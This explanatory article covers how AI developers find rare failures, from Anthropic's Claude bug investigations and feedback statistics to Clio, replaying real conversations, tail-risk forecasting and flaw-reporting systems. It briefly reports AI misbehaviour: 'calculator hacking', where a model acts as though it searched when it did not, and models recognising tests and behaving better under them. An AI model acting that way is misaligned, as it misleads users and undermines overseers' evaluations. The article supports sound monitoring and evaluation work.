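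Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints grew more frequent and persisted. Even then, it didn't immediately connect the jump in negative reports on 29 August with the change it had made that day, because the change seemed ordinary.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem. The company normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on a new version, tries some prompts by hand and releases the version to a small group first. The benchmarks didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a wrong line of code and then corrects it, it may still pass the test, even though a user would see the mistake. The scores were also too noisy to reveal a small decline.

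Reproducing such bugs takes many attempts. If every new conversation had a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, an engineer would need about 370 conversations for a 95% chance of reaching one. Repeating the prompt within one conversation would hardly help, because the follow-up messages would probably go to the same server as the first. The compiler bug was even harder to isolate, because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

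Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The company could see complaints rising, but its engineers often couldn't read the conversations that had gone wrong. Loosening the rules would have helped the engineers but weakened every user's privacy. When a user submits a conversation with a complaint, engineers can read it without looser rules.

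Anthropic says that user reports, though contradictory, helped it separate the bugs by describing specific changes, giving examples of odd behaviour and showing patterns across different uses. For example, after reversing the compiler change for Haiku 3.5, the company noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and it reversed the change for that model too. The account is the company's own and gives no numbers of reports, so outsiders can't check how much the reports contributed overall.

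### How an overall score hides a small fault

A bug that triples the complaints about the answers it affects can be almost invisible in the total. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 1% of a chatbot's answers, and a bug raises this to 3% on 0.8% of requests. Anthropic has not published its thumbs-down rates, so these two are invented. The overall rate becomes

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 3% = 1.016%

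The total has risen by 0.016 percentage points, or 1.6% of its usual level, and ordinary daily variation can easily be larger. For example, the daily number of crash reports that Microsoft received typically varied by about 10% around its average for the month. If a chatbot's thumbs-down rate varied as much, it would move between 0.9% and 1.1% without any fault. More traffic would reduce the variation due to chance, but not the variation due to different users and tasks at weekends.

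If the bug spread to 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise to 1.32%, well outside the usual range. A company that watched only the overall rate might therefore notice nothing for weeks and then see a sudden jump. It would probably look for a cause on the day of the jump, although the bug was much older.

The fault is much easier to see if the developer separates the rates by server. Of a million requests a day, 8,000 would go to the wrong servers. Those would normally produce 80 thumbs-down clicks, give or take about nine, and the bug would raise the number to 240. The developer could notice this within a day if it had recorded which server produced each answer and thought to compare the servers.

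When a developer compares many groups, some will look unusual by chance. If the developer checked 1,000 groups a day and investigated every one whose rate was more than three standard deviations above normal, there would be about one false alarm a day. The invented bug is about 18 standard deviations above normal, so a much stricter threshold would still catch it. A bug that affected only 80 requests a day would not stand out in the same way, because it would raise the expected number of thumbs-down clicks from 0.8 to 2.4, and a count of two or three is common without any fault.

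### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had to sort out another mixture of complaints in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Anthropic's products, not in the models. Customers who used the models directly through its API were unaffected.

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. Claude Code's "effort" setting determines how long the model thinks before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. It reversed the decision on 7 April after more complaints. The tests had measured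 the loss of quality correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, so it meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, at that point. Instead, the program repeated the deletion at every later turn, and Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored. Software that grouped complaints by topic would have separated these into complaints about quality and complaints about billing.

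This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by the company's staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which a short test would never include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the customer version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

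The third change was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation that it had not run before the release showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

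The changes reached different users at different times, so together they again looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before two of the three changes had happened. Anyone looking for a single cause would have found that no start date fitted all the complaints and that reversing one change didn't stop them.

Anthropic credits users with identifying the problems by sending reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posting specific examples online that its engineers could reproduce. A complaint that Claude had become less intelligent was consistent with all three changes, but a report that it kept forgetting its own decisions after the user returned from lunch would have matched only one. An engineer could also have used that report to reproduce the bug.

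## Ways to get representative estimates and find rare failures

To estimate how often conversations go wrong, developers can correct the feedback for uneven response rates or collect judgments that don't depend on who chooses to respond. Finding rare failures takes other methods, which direct engineers to the conversations most likely to contain them or make users' reports easier to act on.

### Weighting the feedback

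Weighting means counting some responses more than others to make up for the missing ones. In the invented chatbot example, users respond to 3% of bad conversations and 1% of good ones. Dividing the 300,000 responses about bad conversations by 0.03 gives 10 million, and dividing the 900,000 about good ones by 0.01 gives 90 million. The estimated share of bad conversations is then 10%, which is the true rate, instead of the 25% in the raw feedback.

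The developer normally doesn't know either rate, and a wrong guess leaves part of the error uncorrected. A developer who guessed that users responded to 2% of bad conversations would get an estimate of 14.3%.

Pollsters have the same problem, since they don't know how willing each candidate's supporters are to answer. They weight by characteristics they can observe, such as age. They divide the population into groups, find the average answer in each group, and combine the averages:

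estimate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × average answer in the group)

This method, called poststratification, assumes that within each group the people who respond have the same opinions, on average, as those who don't.

### The Xbox election polls

The best evidence that weighting can correct a badly skewed sample comes from the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used a poll on the Xbox games console that collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people over the last 45 days of the campaign. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

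Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The possible combinations formed 176,256 groups, with about two respondents per group, far too few for reliable averages. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a regression model that estimates opinion in a sparse group partly from similar groups with more respondents. They then weighted each group's estimate by its share of the electorate in the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their national estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Their average error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points.

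Weighting worked so well here because party and past vote predict the next vote so well. People in the same group mostly intended to vote the same way, so it mattered little which of them answered. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) first weighted the Xbox answers by demographic characteristics alone. When they added party affiliation, they found that much of the apparent movement in opinion had come from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. Gelman, who worked on both studies, explains that a candidate's supporters are more likely to answer polls when the candidate is doing well.

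Weighting a chatbot's feedback by age or country would probably do much less. Suppose that users under 35 have half of all conversations, and that 12% of their conversations go badly, compared with 8% of older users'. The true share of bad conversations is 10%. Younger users respond twice as often as older ones, and both groups respond three times as often to bad conversations as to good ones. In the raw feedback, 26.4% of conversations are bad. Weighting by age corrects for the surplus of young respondents but only lowers the estimate to 24.9%, because dissatisfied people are still over-represented within each age group.

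The nearest equivalent to a past vote would be something that predicts dissatisfaction and is logged for every conversation, such as whether the user rephrased the question. It would be a weaker predictor than a past vote, since users who don't notice an error have no reason to rephrase. The election result also showed how well the Xbox weights had worked, but a developer has to create its own check.

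### Random samples of usage logs

One way to check user feedback is to draw conversations at random from the usage logs and have people or a language model judge them. Users don't need to respond, so their willingness to respond can't distort the result. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, advise developers to start with such a sample. If it contains few problems, they suggest moving on to prompts written to make the system break its rules.

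The developer can also use a random sample to estimate the missing response rates. If 100 of 1,000 random conversations are bad, there is one bad conversation for every nine good ones. The feedback has one bad conversation for every three good ones, so users must be about three times as likely to respond to a bad conversation as to a good one. Because of sampling error, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 2.5 to 3.8. The developer could use it to correct the much larger set of feedback, for instance to compare features that the random sample barely covers. This assumes that response habits are the same for every feature, and the developer would have to measure the ratio again when a new version changed those habits.

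The graders' mistakes also need correcting. Suppose a language model recognises 80% of bad conversations and wrongly marks 5% of good ones as bad. If 10% are truly bad, it will mark 12.5% as bad (8% correctly and 4.5% wrongly). The developer can recover the true share with

true share = (share marked bad − false positive rate) / (share of bad ones recognised − false positive rate)

which gives 7.5 / 75, or 10%. If the false positive rate were really 6%, the estimate would be 11.2%, still close enough for most purposes. For a rare failure, the same mistake would swamp the true rate. To measure the grader's error rates, people have to judge some conversations carefully themselves, and experts often disagree. Nor can any grader tell from a conversation alone whether the advice worked once the user followed it.

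A random sample also represents only the conversations that the developer is allowed to use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. These limits protect privacy but can introduce selection bias. For example, if people use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the sample will contain too few of those questions.

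### Recruited panels

Developers can also ask a recruited panel for judgments, as HUMAINE and PRISM did. Quotas correct the mix of people, but paid participants may not ask the questions they would in ordinary use. To avoid this, a developer could invite randomly selected users to each judge one of their own recent conversations, also chosen at random.

Some invited users will not reply, but a high response rate limits how much this can distort the estimate. Suppose 95% reply and 10% of those say the conversation went badly. The share of bad conversations among everyone invited is then between 9.5%, if all the others had good conversations, and 14.5%, if they all had bad ones. If only 60% reply, with the same 10% reporting a bad conversation, the range is 6% to 46%. For the invented chatbot's ordinary feedback, which has a response rate of 1.2%, the range is 0.3% to 99.1%. Payment and reminders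 can therefore improve the estimate more than inviting more users. These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error and any mistakes in users' judgments.

### Oversampling suspect conversations

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that for rare failures, a random sample gives an estimate that is right on average but very noisy. Developers can reduce the noise by using software to give every conversation a risk score, then sampling high-scoring conversations at a higher, known rate. To correct for the oversampling, they weight each sampled conversation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

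Suppose the software marks 10,000 of a million conversations as suspect, and graders check 1,000 from each group:

| | Suspect | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 99 |
| Conversations graded | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations that each graded one represents | 10 | 990 |
| Failures found, on average | 100 | 0.1 |
| Estimated failures, on average | 1,000 | 99 |

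About 5% of the graded conversations contain the failure, but the weighted estimate averages 0.11%, the true rate. This estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 10,000. Engineers also get about 100 examples of the failure to study, compared with about two in a simple random sample of 2,000.

Chance still affects the result. About nine times out of ten, graders find no failure outside the suspect group, and the estimate is about 1,000 failures. About one time in ten they find one, which adds 990 to the estimate. A poor risk score makes such jumps more common but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection above zero. The score must also not influence the grading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore uses its risk score only to choose content, and uses a language model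 to label it.

Some studies oversample without meeting these conditions. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) started with 59,316 conversations between sales staff and customers, 319 of which had led to a confirmed sale. It sampled 25 of those 319 and 35 of the rest, so sales made up 42% of the sample but about 0.5% of all conversations. The paper includes a warning not to treat the sample's proportions as typical. Weighting could not fully correct them, because the study excluded short conversations from selection.

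Another solution is to report two samples separately. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models use long conversation histories, sampled some messages regardless of whether answering them required memory. In that sample, 3.4% depended on something much earlier in the history. The paper calls this estimate "the honest one" and uses a second sample, with a high proportion of such messages, for comparisons that need more cases to be precise.

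Developers have several ways to choose suspect conversations. OpenAI uses language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. It found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain misbehaviour, so graders would find about twice as much per hour, a modest help with a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Another OpenAI tool, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations for evaluation, according to OpenAI's research blog.

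### Grouping conversations with Clio

A risk score requires some idea of what to look for. Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) to find patterns that nobody had anticipated. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings. A model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse without reading any conversations.

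In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test did not measure how well Clio finds faults. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. Anthropic then compared Clio's groups with the results of an existing safety classifier. The classifier had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

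Protecting privacy makes rare faults harder to find. For general research, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 conversations. A run on a million conversations would include only about ten cases of a fault that occurs once in 100,000. Reaching 50 cases would take five million conversations and cost about $2,400. For the invented hospital's fault, which affects 100 of a billion conversations a day, it would take 500 million conversations and cost about $244,000.

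Even then, the cases might not end up in one group. If Clio sorted by topic, conversations with a wrong dose of children's medicine would be grouped with many others in which the dose was right. Anthropic switches off the size limits for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

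Google's Urania gives a stronger privacy guarantee. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such tools, describes it as a version of Clio with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the published result. Urania achieves this partly by adding random noise to the size of each group. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study requests to its image generator without looking at users' images or conversations. The same guarantee hides any pattern that depends on a single conversation, so Urania is much better for studying common uses than for finding rare faults.

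### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can also use past conversations to test a model before its release. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. A language model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The researchers used the share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate in real traffic, then compared the forecast with the actual rate after release.

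When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, cover only banned content. For that content, the tests got the direction right 54% of the time, while the replayed conversations got it right 92% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

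However, for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly changed. The researchers' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

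Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

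The researchers found that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But that failure was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

The method assumes that users will ask the new model the same kinds of things as the old one, which is less likely if the new model has new abilities. Tool use is also difficult to test because the model can't safely edit real files or send real messages, so another model has to imitate the results. In a trial on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a model asked to tell the real session from the imitation chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

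### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that don't occur in a test. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that it refuses once might still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test prompt and use the highest values to predict the highest values among many more prompts.

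Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large *n*

log(−log Q(n)) = c − d × log n

The constants *c* and *d* come from the ten highest probabilities in the test. According to the formula, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same fraction. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

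| Number of prompts (*n*) | Q(*n*) | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably contain no failures. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts.

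Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In the main experiments, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

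These experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated many answers and looked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing that keyword.

The method is sensitive to chance because it relies on only ten prompts. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble later ones, whereas real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion conversations would require a factor of a million. Someone has to define the behaviour in advance, so the method can't discover an unknown fault.

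Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples, and newer methods try to reduce the number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the idea of oversampling to answers. It creates an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This method took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

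Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report an even larger saving with a less safe variant of a small model, Qwen 3 4B. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no second model and generates more continuations of the half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. The paper describes such research as still at an early stage.

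### Better reports from users

None of these methods replaces users who notice something no engineer has thought of, but developers can make reporting easier. When Frik and colleagues tested their prototype, all 13 eBay users noticed thumbs icons below an answer, but some missed icons on top of an image. Users also disagreed about whether a thumb applied to one answer or to the whole feature, so the same click could mean different things. A label such as "Share feedback on image" would make it clearer what the user is rating.

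Most participants liked having a short list of common problems and an optional text box. The list helps a company send the report to the right team, and the text gives engineers the details. But many existing forms don't list harm or bias, or list them only deep in a menu, so users may not realise that the company wants to hear about them. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and doubted they could recognise a privacy violation, so Frik and colleagues recommend phrases such as "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue". They also recommend a separate "Report a problem" option for people who don't think of a thumbs-down as a serious report.

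Reviews by 24 eBay staff also informed these recommendations, but the study did not measure whether the new form brought in more reports or more useful ones.

Users with relevant experience can find problems that a developer's staff would miss. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had asked users to look for harmful behaviour in their AI products. The interviewees found it hard to recruit the right users, and to guide them without passing on the team's blind spots. They also warned against deciding by majority vote, which can hide the bias that the exercise is meant to uncover. If three of 50 testers speak Hungarian and all three report an insulting translation, a majority vote would dismiss their report even though the other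 47 testers cannot judge the translation.

### Structured flaw reports

Researchers and journalists outside the company also find faults, but often don't know where to report them. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on behalf of a group of experts, Longpre (2025) says that people who find faults usually keep quiet, email one company or post on social media. He contrasts this with ordinary software security, where researchers have some legal protection and can earn rewards. Google alone paid $12 million in such rewards in a year.

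Longpre proposes a standard form for reporting the information a company needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. A coordinated system would send the report to everyone who could help fix the flaw. A prompt that gets around the safety training of Meta's Llama might also work on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a report sent only to Meta could leave the others exposed. He also wants legal protection and rewards for people who report flaws in good faith.

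The system did not yet exist when he gave the talk, so his case rests mainly on the success of similar practices in software security. AI flaws may be harder to reproduce than security bugs, because the same prompt can fail once and then succeed many times. A useful form would therefore include fields for how many times the reporter tried the prompt and how often it failed.

A reporting system could also attract many low-quality reports written by language models, which can fill in every field of a form in seconds. Rewards would give people a reason to send them. Suppose a company receives 100 genuine reports a day and can check 200. If it also receives 9,900 plausible but false ones, staff who check reports in random order will reach only two genuine ones a day on average.

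Looking up the reported conversation in the usage logs, if the reporter agrees and the company still has it, would be a better way to check a report than rerunning the prompt. Software could rerun each prompt and discard the report if nothing went wrong, but that would remove genuine reports of intermittent faults along with many false ones. If a fault affects 0.8% of new conversations, as one of the Claude bugs did at first, ten automatic attempts have only about an 8% chance of reproducing it. Banning machine-written reports would go too far, because a language model can also help someone describe a real fault clearly.

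### Evaluation without the developer's logs

Most methods that use real conversations require the developer's logs, so outside researchers often rely on data from volunteers. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by replaying 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The resulting forecasts of model misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

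That is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI also found that the kinds of misbehaviour that were more common in WildChat tended to be more common in real traffic, across a range from very common to very rare. A sample of 100,000 still can't show much about failures rarer than about three in 100,000. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal an intention to deceive. For the kinds of misbehaviour where graders normally use that reasoning, the average error was a factor of 3.1 without it and 2.5 with it, but this difference could be due to chance.

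WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its users talked to older versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues ask other companies to run the same comparison on their own models, which outsiders can't do without access to the logs.
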